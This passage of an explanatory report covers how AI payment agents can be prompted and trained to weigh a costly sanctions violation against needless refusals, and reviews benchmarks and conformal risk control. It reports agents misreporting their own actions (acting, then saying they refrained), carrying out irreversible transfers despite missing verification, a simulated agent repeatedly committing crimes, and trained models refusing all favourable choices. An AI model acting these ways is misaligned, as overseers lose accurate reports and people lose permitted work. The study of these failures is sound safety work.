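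The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage, from 0 to 100. The models abstained more often as the percentage rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered because its confidence was above the threshold. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

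Both sets of findings can hold because a model can base its decisions on its confidence without adjusting them to the penalty for an error. Suppose a model abstains whenever it is less than 77% confident. Changing its confidence would change its decisions, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would have no effect, as in RiskEval. A firm's model that worked this way would be cautious about doubtful suppliers but would not become more cautious if the penalty for a violation rose.

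The models in the March study did adjust somewhat to stated thresholds, so wording probably explains part of the difference too. Those prompts included a percentage threshold, an instruction to rate confidence first, and abstention as a numbered option. In RiskEval, the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, supports this explanation. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models refused only 6 to 42% of difficult science questions. When the choice was a pure gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93 to 99% of the time.

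The models could therefore reason about expected value but often didn't while solving a problem. Wu and colleagues used separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision. On the science questions, with a penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not help. Separate prompts lowered average scores when guessing was worthwhile, so they are better suited to agents whose errors carry high penalties.

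Moon's results limit this explanation, because small models ignored even a plainly stated percentage. Larger models may do better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried confidence targets on four frontier models. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90% they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

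None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Claude Sonnet 5 appears only in UtilityBench, whose main comparison gave models a hint about refusing but did not state the cost of each error. A firm that uses a newer model should therefore measure how that model responds to stated costs before assuming it has or lacks these weaknesses.

### Penalties that follow the act

A firm might instead tell its agent that it will be punished for violations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties in a simulated town of ten agents, all running Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. In the third of the paper's four studies, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender lost points if the report was proven.

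One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. After a penalty, the typical offender committed another crime within one simulated hour. Anchor treated reports against it as further conflict rather than as a cost.

Anchor's profile encouraged this behavior by telling it to "manufacture productive conflict" and to use physical confrontations. Crime also gained points on average. An act of intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even when every valid report led to a penalty, the expected loss was about 69 points, so an agent that calculated perfectly would have continued too. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when the record made proof certain and 28 when proof depended on witnesses, which suggests that penalties may have influenced them.

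The experiment therefore suggests that a penalty may not outweigh a goal in the agent's instructions, but it is weak evidence that agents ignore penalties in general. An accounts department could create a milder version of this conflict by telling an agent to clear every invoice by Friday and to avoid violations. A sanctions penalty falls on the firm, usually long after the payment, and does not affect the agent unless someone changes its instructions, training or permissions.

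### What an instruction should contain

Since naming an option affects behaviour more than changing a number, the instruction should list the permitted actions and say when to choose each. It should describe review as a proper result, because models respond to the value placed on abstaining. Conditions that the agent can check are more useful than a general request for caution. For the running example, the central part might read:

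> For each invoice, choose PAY, REVIEW or REFUSE. Choose REFUSE if the payee's account number is on the sanctions list or a reviewer has already refused this payment. Otherwise, choose REVIEW if the payee's name, address, phone number, email address, bank or known owners resemble a listed party, or if its ownership has changed since the last payment. REVIEW is a correct result, even when the payee turns out to be lawful. A deadline is never a reason to choose PAY. A prohibited payment costs about $400,000, a needless refusal $50 and a review $20.

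The instruction should state the costs because they explain its purpose and may help the agent with cases that the conditions don't cover. But the firm should not expect the agent to derive a threshold of 1 in 20,000 from them. If the firm wants to use the model's estimate of risk, it should ask for the probability in a separate prompt that doesn't mention the deadline, and have ordinary software compare the estimate with the threshold.

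Other parts of the prompt, such as a target for the number of invoices paid or praise for finishing without help, can discourage the agent from sending invoices to review. Even harmless requests can matter. In Moon's test, abstention was 9% when the prompt asked for brief replies, compared with 20% under the standard wording. Whenever the firm changes the model or any part of the prompt, it should therefore rerun the same set of invoices and count both the prohibited payees the agent pays and the lawful ones it sends to review.

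## Training a model to weigh the two errors unequally

Unlike instructions, training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers have tried to train models to avoid the costlier error by rewarding them for abstaining, fine-tuning them on worked decisions and giving them a cautious character. They tested these methods on puzzles, quiz questions, gambles and cases from public datasets, but not on real payments, using open models with 1.7 to 31 billion parameters.

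### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether a prompt would be enough without training. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. On 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained, although their error rates ranged from 6 to 36%. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o abstained 5% of the time with no stated penalty and 21% of the time with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek V3 noticed that one maths problem was ambiguous, wrote out "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number.

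The researchers blame reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common stage of training in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. A right answer usually earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. Reinforced Hesitation changes only the reward. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses λ points, the error penalty. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues proposed the same scoring rule for tests.

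Each training round begins with a batch of problems and a line that permits the model to answer "I don't know". The model writes eight responses to each problem. A program scores them, deducting half the error penalty for a response in the wrong format. An update then makes responses that scored above the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

In the main experiment, copies of the small model Qwen3-1.7B trained on 80,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each copy had a different penalty. The copy with no penalty almost never abstained, and 84% of its answers were right. Accuracy on the puzzles the models answered was 95% with a penalty of 1, 97% with a penalty of 2, and more than 99% with a penalty of 10. With penalties from 1 to 5, the models learned to abstain mostly on the harder puzzles, declining 60 to 95% of those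 and 5 to 10% of the easier ones.

A second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. The last column below shows the average score per problem if a wrong answer loses 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | Almost none | −0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | About 6% | 0.25 |
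| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.35 |

Training with a penalty of 10 gave the best score, but it reduced right answers by about 26 per 100 problems while reducing wrong ones by about 9. In a payment system, those lost right answers would be needless refusals or reviews.

The researchers also compared Reinforced Hesitation with training a model to state its confidence and letting code apply the threshold. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did. This is some evidence for training the model to make the decision itself, at least with penalties up to 10.

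### From a penalty of 20 to a cost ratio of 8,000

With a penalty of 20, the puzzle model started abstaining on every problem, probably because training pushed it to abstain early on, before it was accurate enough to gain from answering. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the expected reward for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 20, or −3.2, while abstaining scores 0. Once all eight responses to a problem are abstentions, they all get the same score, so the update doesn't favor any of them.

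The model with a penalty of 10 came close to the same result. It abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about a quarter of the way through training, but on only about 10% near the end. A developer who stopped the run early would have concluded that the method had failed.

In the running example, if the agent can only pay or refuse, the error penalty equals the cost ratio of 8,000, which is 400 times the penalty at which the puzzle model collapsed.

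A penalty of 8,000 might still work on invoices despite that collapse. Most payees are lawful, so an agent that pays everything would still earn slightly more than one that refuses everything. But among 80,000 invoices, as many as there were training puzzles, only about 8 would go to prohibited payees. The agent could pay invoices without penalty for most of the run, then receive a reward of −8,000 for a single mistake. The puzzle training also limited the size of each update, as many training programs do, and such a limit would remove much of the difference between a penalty of 8,000 and one of 20.

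The developer can avoid extreme penalties by changing the mix of training examples, as in Elkan's method for conventional classifiers. Lawful payees outnumber prohibited ones by 9,999 to 1 among real invoices. A training set with equal numbers of each raises the ratio of prohibited to lawful payees by a factor of 9,999, so the penalty should shrink by the same factor, from 8,000 to 0.8. If the agent can also ask for a review, the penalty falls from 19,999 to 2. These values are much more promising than the original ones because the puzzle models learned to abstain selectively at penalties of 1 and 2.

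This approach has its own difficulties:

- The firm sees about 20 prohibited invoices a year, so it would have to invent most of its prohibited examples, including cases of concealed ownership.
- The rewards are only as good as the labels. If the firm's records show an undiscovered violation as a lawful payment, training will reward the model for making it.
- The model's probabilities would need correcting, like those of any classifier trained on rebalanced data.

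### One model for several penalties

A firm with both routine and urgent invoices might want one model that adjusts to the penalty in its instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one on MATH by choosing penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random and stating them in the prompt. The model abstained more often as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points among separately trained models. A model trained only with the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. The researchers suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

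Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a similarly weak response in Qwen3-14B. They trained it on trivia questions with confidence targets of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. The share of questions it answered was only about 2 percentage points lower at the 85% target.

Training made the model more selective overall. In the best version, it answered 28% of questions instead of 79%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 43% to 22%. But the researchers could not establish which features of the training helped. They compared several versions, including one whose reward changed with the stated target and one whose reward stayed fixed, and the better version differed between training runs.

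They also explain how the unequal weighting of errors can have no effect on training. Their reward subtracts the target from the score for every answer. At a target of 65%, a right answer gets 0.35 points and a wrong one gets -0.65. At 85%, they get 0.15 and -0.85. The difference is 1 point in both cases. Because the update compares responses to the same question, the target matters only if at least one response abstains. If all of them are answers, the model learns only to prefer right ones. A developer should therefore check that an agent sometimes chooses review before using this kind of training, and first fine-tune it on examples of review if it never does.

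Terven and colleagues had clearer success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a second copy to judge its answers. The system showed an answer only if the judge's calibrated probability exceeded the target. With the original model's own calibrated confidence, the system showed answers to 20% of the trivia questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong. With the trained judge, it showed answers to 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The judge also did better on a second set of questions, but the system still scored slightly below one that never answered. The calibration came from the first set, so an old calibration may not hold when a firm starts buying in a new market.

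The software around a model can also undo its training. When the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it again, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but responses that were neither right nor abstentions, mostly errors, rose from 3% to 7%. That may be a good trade for puzzles, but in a payment system, a program that automatically resubmits held invoices would eventually get some prohibited payments approved. The program should therefore treat the agent's first request for review as final.

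### Fine-tuning for coherent decisions

Reinforced Hesitation rewards a model based on the result of its decision. Yamin and colleagues instead trained models on worked examples of how to decide, because the small models they tested often made decisions that didn't match their own probability estimates.

The 200 cases draw on 20 public datasets. One concerns a student who has passed none of their courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. The model should therefore offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

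The researchers use two measures to separate the ways a decision can go wrong. *Belief distortion error* measures how far the model's probability moves when the model is told the costs. The researchers ask for the probability five times without mentioning costs and average the answers. They then present the same evidence with the costs in a new conversation and ask again. Because the evidence is the same, the probability should change only by random variation, which they estimate separately.

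*Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of actions that contradict the probability stated in the same response. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that the student will drop out, lowers the estimate to 12% when given the costs, and then withholds support. The estimate has shifted by 18 percentage points, and the action contradicts the new estimate because 12% is still above the 9% threshold for offering support.

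An agent that makes payments could have either fault. An urgent invoice might lead it to judge the supplier less likely to be blocked, although urgency is not evidence about who owns the supplier. Or it might correctly estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000 and pay anyway.

For training, the researchers paired each model's original probability with the action that follows from it. They did not use the real outcomes because they wanted to make the model's actions match its beliefs, not to make those beliefs more accurate. Some versions learned to give only a probability and an action, while others learned to write out the calculation first.

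Before training, when the models gave short answers, the costs moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Training on short answers reduced this excess to between 2 and 12 points. It also made decisions more consistent, and the improvement carried over almost fully to subjects outside the training data.

The training carried over less well to new descriptions of the same costs. The researchers had presented the costs in eight ways, for example as an insurance premium, a bet or a ratio, and left some types out of training. On those types, the versions that gave short answers still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43% of cases. When three of the larger models wrote out the calculation, they contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases on the types used in training. On the types left out of training, two of those three did worse than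 they had with written reasoning before training. A firm that uses this method should therefore train on the descriptions its agent will see, such as late fees, lost discounts and penalties, and test again whenever those descriptions change.

#### Declining to decide when a cost is missing

An agent may also have to process an invoice without being told the cost of one or both errors. To train models for this, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the decision problems and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one stating how long the academic support takes. The model should then report its probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose an action.

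Without training, models that gave short answers correctly identified which costs were present or missing in only 11 to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93%. But training one model both to notice missing costs and to make decisions made its decisions worse. The researchers therefore combined two models. One, the gate, stops if a cost is missing and otherwise passes the case to the other for a decision. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six models, with 88 to 99% of cases correct.

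In the running example, the gate would stop an urgent shipping invoice if nobody had estimated the cost of delaying it. The agent should then ask a person instead of assuming a refusal costs the usual $50.

These experiments differ greatly from sanctions decisions. One error cost at most 10 times as much as the other, compared with 8,000 times in the running example. They also measured consistency, not accuracy.

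### Constant absolute risk aversion

A third approach is to give a model a disposition, a tendency that should also govern its behaviour in situations outside its training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this with risk aversion in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They hoped that a sufficiently risk-averse AI system with harmful goals would accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people rather than gamble on seizing much more. They were not trying to prevent payment errors.

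A risk-averse agent may prefer a sure sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff. The researchers define how strong this preference should be with constant absolute risk aversion, which gives a gain or loss of x dollars the utility

u(x) = −e^(−αx).

The number α sets the degree of caution, and here it is 0.01 per dollar. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an average payoff of $50. The two outcomes have utilities of about −0.368 and −1, which average −0.684. A sure payment of about $38 has the same utility, so the agent should choose the coin flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

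The aversion is "constant" because the agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choice. A trainer can therefore mark an answer without knowing how much money the agent has. Utility can never rise above zero, so large gains add very little, but losses count heavily. A loss of $500 has a utility of about −148.

An agent can weigh the two errors unequally without being risk-averse. Even if it values every dollar equally, it pays without review only when the chance of a $400,000 loss is below 1 in 20,000. Risk aversion makes it more cautious. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the agent would give up about $399,000 to avoid a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $400,000, so it would never pay an invoice without review. With α at one millionth per dollar, it would treat the $400,000 loss as a loss of about $492,000, and its limit for paying without review would move only to about 1 in 25,000. A firm that wants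 extra caution about large losses therefore has to choose α to suit the amounts it has at stake.

### Training from a written constitution

Dhoot and colleagues described the character they wanted in a constitution, a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements. In each training step, the model answers open-ended questions about risky choices without seeing the constitution. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to produce each piece of those answers. The update then moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. This is meant to make the model behave as if the constitution were always in its prompt.

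This training requires no labelled answers. The researchers used 960 questions on subjects from personal finance to farming, and trained each model on 24 to 31 million tokens (pieces of text) from its own responses. They left out menus of gambles with stated probabilities so that they could test whether the caution carried over to those menus. The table shows how often each model chose the gamble that the formula recommends, using the best of 12 constitutions for each model.

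| Model | Before training | After training | Constitution in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% |

All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt, but the training worked well only on the Gemma models. Those models changed little during the first 2 million tokens, so someone who ran only a short trial could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

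The wording of the constitution also mattered, and declarative statements worked better than procedural ones on all four models. Declarative statements describe the character, as in "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", while procedural statements describe what to do in a situation, such as how to start whenever a decision involves money. With the simplest constitution, Gemma 4 31B chose the recommended gamble 83% of the time after declarative training and 56% after procedural training. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

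The constitution limits the character's caution to its own resources and has it follow the user's attitude to risk when handling the user's money. On gambles with a user's money, the best version of Gemma 4 31B chose the cautious option the formula recommended 26% of the time, up from 21% before training. A firm's paying agent always handles somebody else's money, so its constitution should apply the caution to the principal's money too.

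### Tool calls and over-caution

An agent makes payments through tool calls, so one test required the models to commit to a choice by calling a tool. After training, they chose correctly in 90 to 100% of 70 cases, up from 33 to 73% before. This is encouraging because the training used only open-ended conversation.

However, the more cautious option was right in all those cases. Another test used 64 gambles close to the point where the agent should be indifferent, and accepting was right in every case. All four models accepted every gamble before training. After training, the two Qwen models still accepted at least 97%, but Gemma 4 12B accepted only 59% and Gemma 4 31B accepted none.

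After training, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on the tool-call test, apparently because it had learned to choose the safer option without calculating anything. In another test, it had to decide how much of a budget to put into a gamble, and it chose zero every time. The original model accepted all 64 favourable gambles with the constitution in its prompt, so the fault came from the training and not from the constitution. An agent with the same habit would send every invoice in the running example to review, at a cost of $4 million a year.

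### Larger stakes and side effects

A model that learns caution with small sums may not apply it to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option in about 2% of the cases with the largest stakes. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to about 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, to 39%.

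The transfer is substantial, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is too inconsistent to be a reliable failsafe. A firm has an easier task because it can include $400,000 losses in its training examples.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the methods based on worked answers with their own models. One method, tie training, includes some examples in which two or three options are equally good. Gemma 4 31B trained this way got 89% of the main gambles correct, almost as many as with character training. It also accepted every favourable gamble in the test for over-caution and chose the recommended option for 81% of gambles with a user's money. But tie training left Qwen3.8-27B no more cautious than before. The better method depends on the model, so a firm should compare the methods on the model it plans to use.

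Character training also had the unintended effect of making all four models more likely, on average, to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to 72%. Training the same model to be an unrelated character, who looks after a small mineral museum, raised it to 53%, so the training method may account for part of the change. An agent with this preference might pay an invoice today instead of waiting for ownership records, although nobody has tested that. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on average.

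### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in the data they need and in how they fail:

| | Reinforced Hesitation | Fine-tuning for coherence | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | About 4,000 to 80,000 problems with known answers | 200 cases with stated costs, in many versions | A constitution and 960 questions without answers |
| Generalisation | Carried over to an unseen set of medical questions | Good on new subjects, weaker on new descriptions of costs | Good on tool calls, mixed on other resources |
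| Excess refusal | Constant abstention at a penalty of 20 | The gate sometimes stopped cases with complete information | One model rejected every favourable gamble |
| Side effects | Fewer right answers as the penalty rose | Some models did worse on unfamiliar descriptions | Stronger preference for immediate rewards |

For the running example, fine-tuning for coherence is the easiest place to start because the firm can write the cases and costs itself. The main benefits would be more stable probabilities and an agent that detects missing costs. Training the agent to match its action to the probability is less valuable because ordinary software can do that without training.

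Reinforced Hesitation directly penalises prohibited payments, but it needs many realistic examples of them. It would suit a bank or a screening company with years of investigated cases better than a firm that sees 20 cases a year. Character training needs the least data but gives the least control over how cautious the model becomes, so it cannot replace a numerical threshold.

With any of these methods, the training set should include lawful suppliers that look suspicious, such as a company whose name includes a listed person's surname but which has a different address and different owners. Paying should be the right action for some of them. If caution is correct in every difficult example, the model can get a perfect score by learning to refuse.

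## When to hold a payment, ask a person or refuse

An agent that should not yet pay an invoice can hold the payment, ask a person or refuse. Holding delays the payment while the agent looks for more facts, such as a missing ownership record. Asking passes the decision to a reviewer and delays the payment until the reviewer answers. Refusing ends the transaction unless a person reopens it.

### Why none of the three is always safe

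Holding a payment works only while there is time to wait. A late payment can bring a fee or lose the firm a shipment, and a hold with no end date is in effect a refusal, even if nobody decided to refuse. Asking a person also takes time, and the reviewer may be away or wrong.

Refusing can break the law if it sends property back to a blocked person. US sanctions law distinguishes blocking property (freezing it) from rejecting a transaction. Rejecting means declining a prohibited transaction when there is nothing to freeze, according to the National Law Review. In an example from OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a customer tells a bank to wire money to a blocked person, and the bank should freeze the money and report it. A 2007 enforcement action against Wachovia Bank concerned a transfer that the bank rejected when it should have blocked it, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ 36*,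 a commentary on the rule. A firm whose agent orders a payment to a blocked supplier may therefore lose access to the money even if the supplier never receives it.

The regulation reproduced in TURBOFAC's *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR 501.604* requires any US person, not only a bank, to report a prohibited transaction that they reject. Reports of rejected transactions and of blocked property are both due to OFAC within 10 business days. OFAC also requires a report by 30 September each year on property that was still blocked on 30 June. The penalty for a late report on blocked property can be up to $3,642, or up to $7,289 after 30 days, and OFAC may add $1,459 for every further 30 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An agent that refuses a payment and closes the file without telling anyone could therefore leave the firm with a reporting violation.

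A firm that freezes property because of mistaken identity or a typing error may release it and file a report. But if a blocked person has an interest in the property, releasing it without permission can lead to a civil penalty. While the facts are uncertain, the safest default is to leave the money where it is. The table applies this to the running example.

| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| A record is missing or a search has failed | Hold, search again, then ask a person |
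| The payee resembles a listed party | Ask a person and move no money in the meantime |
| The payee is blocked and the firm holds its deposit | Freeze the deposit and alert the person who files reports |
| The payment is prohibited but there is nothing to freeze | Refuse and alert the person who files reports |
| Nobody has answered by the deadline | Refuse unless the risk is below 1 in 8,000 |

The last row uses the threshold for an ordinary invoice when the agent can only pay or refuse. A reviewer's silence should never count as approval.

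### Finishing every check before the commit step

The order of the agent's steps matters as much as its judgement. TURBOFAC's *OFAC interpretive guidance letter FAC No. GEN 594137* suggests that OFAC will not let financial institutions screen money after crediting it to an account, even if they can freeze it before the recipient uses it. An agent that pays first and investigates afterwards is in a worse position, because the firm usually can't freeze money that has reached a supplier's bank. The agent should work in this order:

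1. Use read-only tools to collect the payee's name, account number, contact details, bank and owners.
2. Confirm that the sanctions list is current and that every search returned a result. A failed search is not evidence that the payee is lawful.
3. Apply the hard limits and estimate the risk.
4. Choose whether to pay, hold, ask or refuse, and record the reason.
5. Before paying, check that the payee's details and the list have not changed since the search.
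6. Make the payment.

Some tasks contain several acts that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling one order and paying for another. The agent should finish the checks for all of them before starting any. Otherwise it may cancel the old order and then find that it cannot lawfully pay the new supplier.

### AgentAbstain: the same task with and without a reason to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop in time, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and abstain from the other. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools. For example, the instruction might require a verification tool that only one version provides.

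An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that decides at random scores at most 25%. When a task involves changing something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call. A language model also judges whether the agent's final message refuses, asks a question or flags the problem. Its verdict differed from that of most human judges on four of 200 sampled responses.

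None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were effectively tied for first place, at 59.5% and 59.4%.

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both correct | Both correct, high stakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.3% | 61.3% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 24.0% |
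| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 36.4% |

The high-stakes tasks require an irreversible act with serious consequences, often on a much larger scale than usual. One task was to send $5 million from a personal bank account that held $4,825. GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send it, and only the lack of money stopped them. Liu and colleagues call this "accidental safety". Counting only completed transfers would have made the models look restrained.

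In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained, the agent acted first and then said it had refrained. On tasks that involved changing something, the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Both models made a $500 transfer after acknowledging that the required verification tool was missing. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An accounts department should therefore check the payment log, not the agent's message, to find out whether money has moved.

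Agents often carried on after receiving a reason to stop. In some tasks, only a tool's result revealed that reason, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the result. One instruction allowed a cancellation only if verification succeeded, but the verification tool was broken. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped, but GPT-5.5 called the tool five times, got an error each time and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool and confirmed the customer's identity from account records instead.

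A stricter prompt helped the models that abstained too little. It told them to check each request for gaps and contradictions and not to proceed if a check failed. The share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash handled correctly rose from 40% to 63%. For Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, the share fell from 59% to 51%, because the model abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done.

These scores don't predict how many prohibited payments an agent would make. Half of the tasks call for abstention, compared with 1 payee in 10,000 in the running example, and Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or Gemini 4. Most models ran each task only once, so differences of a few points mean little. But the results are strong evidence that a firm should not infer an agent's restraint from its skill. Within a pair of tasks, a model that succeeded at acting was, if anything, slightly less likely to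 succeed at abstaining.

Liu and colleagues also describe a checkpoint that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian proposed. It stops a tool call if the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The agent then asks for clarification, makes a limited number of further checks or hands the case to a person. Because the response depends on the kind of doubt, reviewers don't spend time on a missing record that another search would find.

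### Choosing which cases go to a person

Selective prediction is the study of models that decide some cases and abstain on the rest. A model's coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its risk is the error rate among those cases. In the earlier screening example, the agent paid 180,000 of 200,000 invoices without review, and one of those payments was prohibited. Its coverage was about 90% and its risk about 1 in 180,000. A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk.

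Kotte gives the smallest share of cases on which a model must abstain to reach a target risk. If the model would make errors at rate μ when deciding everything, and the target is α, the share is at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

For a model with a 24% error rate and a 10% target, the formula gives a minimum abstention rate of 15.6%. In the running example, paying every invoice gives an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and a risk budget of 0.1 violations a year requires a rate of 1 in 2 million. The agent must therefore abstain on at least about 20 invoices a year. To abstain on so few, it would have to rank nearly every prohibited payee as riskier than every lawful one. The screening example met the same budget only by sending about 182,000 invoices a year to review, so nearly all of those reviews came from imperfect ranking. Better ownership data could reduce reviews far more than a better threshold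 could.

The score must also measure the relevant kind of uncertainty. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) examines whether the signal behind a threshold does this. An agent may be very confident that it has read an invoice correctly without knowing who owns the supplier.

Selective prediction is based only on how likely the agent is to be wrong, whereas learning to defer also takes into account how likely the reviewer is to be wrong. A developer trains the system on cases with known outcomes and on people's decisions in those cases, so that it refers cases to a person when the person is likely to do better.

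Suppose two payees each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being prohibited. The first has a name similar to a listed party's, and reviewers miss 2% of prohibited payees of that kind. The second has a chain of shell companies, and reviewers miss 40%. Review costs $20 plus the expected loss from a miss, for a total of $28 for the first payee and $180 for the second. Refusing either costs about $50, so the agent should send the first to a reviewer and refuse the second until it provides ownership documents. A rule based only on the agent's own doubt would treat them alike. The main obstacle to training a system that also accounts for reviewers' errors is again the shortage of prohibited examples.

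### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold from past cases without assuming that the agent's probabilities are accurate. Suppose investigators have confirmed 199 payees as prohibited, and the agent has given each one a different risk score. The firm sets the threshold at the lowest of those scores, so the agent would have sent all 199 to review. If the next prohibited payee is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The agent pays it without review only if its score is the lowest, which has a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5%.

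*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends this reasoning to other kinds of loss. Let λ be a setting that makes the agent more cautious as it rises, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on past case i, between 0 and 1. With n past cases and a target of α, the developer chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a phone, limiting the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out.

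The guarantee is an average over all the sets of past cases the firm might have collected. In the example with 199 payees, there is a 37% chance that the agent's true miss rate is above 0.5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 1%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) warns that this kind of guarantee can fail for a particular deployment if results vary widely. An average guarantee needs only 199 cases here, while 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 0.5% would need about 600. At 20 prohibited invoices a year, even 199 would take ten years to collect.

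The proof also assumes exchangeability, meaning past and future cases could be shuffled without changing their probabilities. The assumption fails if the firm enters a new market, OFAC sanctions a new industry or blocked suppliers learn how to avoid suspicion. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 combinations where the model's error rate exceeded the target. The method missed its target in 14, and so did a version that adjusted the threshold after each result. A monitor that received the true answer for every case, including those where the model abstained, correctly certified none of the 16. A firm rarely learns the truth about payees it has not investigated, so it would struggle to run such a monitor. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that after such a change, the user may have to recalibrate or accept a gap in the guarantee.

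The loss must also never rise as the agent becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. A payment system could break the condition if extra caution sent so many invoices to review that tired reviewers missed more prohibited ones, and a developer who calibrates only the agent would not notice. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) likewise controls when the software decides but does not specify how the human review should be designed.

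### Learning from a mentor when to act alone

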